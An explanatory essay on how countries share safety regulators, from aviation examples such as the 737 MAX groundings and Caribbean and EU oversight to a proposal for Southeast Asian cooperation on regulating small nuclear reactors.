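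A country that relies on a foreign regulator's approval can still act alone. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Many other countries followed before the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on 13 March.

Small countries also share aviation inspectors. Six Eastern Caribbean states have a single regulator that licenses and inspects their airlines. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office lends inspectors to island states, but each government decides whether to ground an airline. In Europe, a central agency approves aircraft designs and audits the national authorities, which still inspect most airlines.

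Shared regulators have had mixed results. The FAA downgraded the Eastern Caribbean states, so sharing a regulator does not guarantee that countries meet the standard. Airlines in the EU's Eastern European members became much safer, although the shared system may explain only part of the improvement. EU law also obliged those countries to follow the common rules, an advantage few other regions could copy.

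Tan and Liaw (2026), in *Unlocking ASEAN's nuclear potential*, suggest that Southeast Asian countries cooperate on regulating small reactors by agreeing on common terms, forms of evidence and basic safety requirements. None of the ten or so members of ASEAN, the regional association, runs a commercial nuclear plant, and most will probably need close to a decade to prepare. If every country reviews the same design alone, suppliers will submit almost identical evidence in different formats, and several small regulators will struggle with the same difficult questions.

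The proposal makes sense, but it would do less for safety than a shared regulator with its own inspectors. Tan and Liaw work for Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy that Singapore has hired to study advanced reactors. They also hope that common rules will make projects cheaper and easier to finance. Faster reviews would not necessarily be better, and common rules for small reactors would be less useful to Vietnam, which is planning two large plants.

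Britain and Sweden are trying something similar. Their regulators held a workshop after a Swedish utility chose Rolls-Royce small reactors in June 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Building the foundations for regulatory collaboration* (2026). Sweden has regulated reactors for decades, so its experts can challenge the British ones. A group of Southeast Asian countries new to nuclear power would have nobody to do this unless they hired experienced outsiders, as the Emirates did. Each country would also need its own inspectors at the plant, with the authority to order a shutdown immediately, without consulting a committee abroad.
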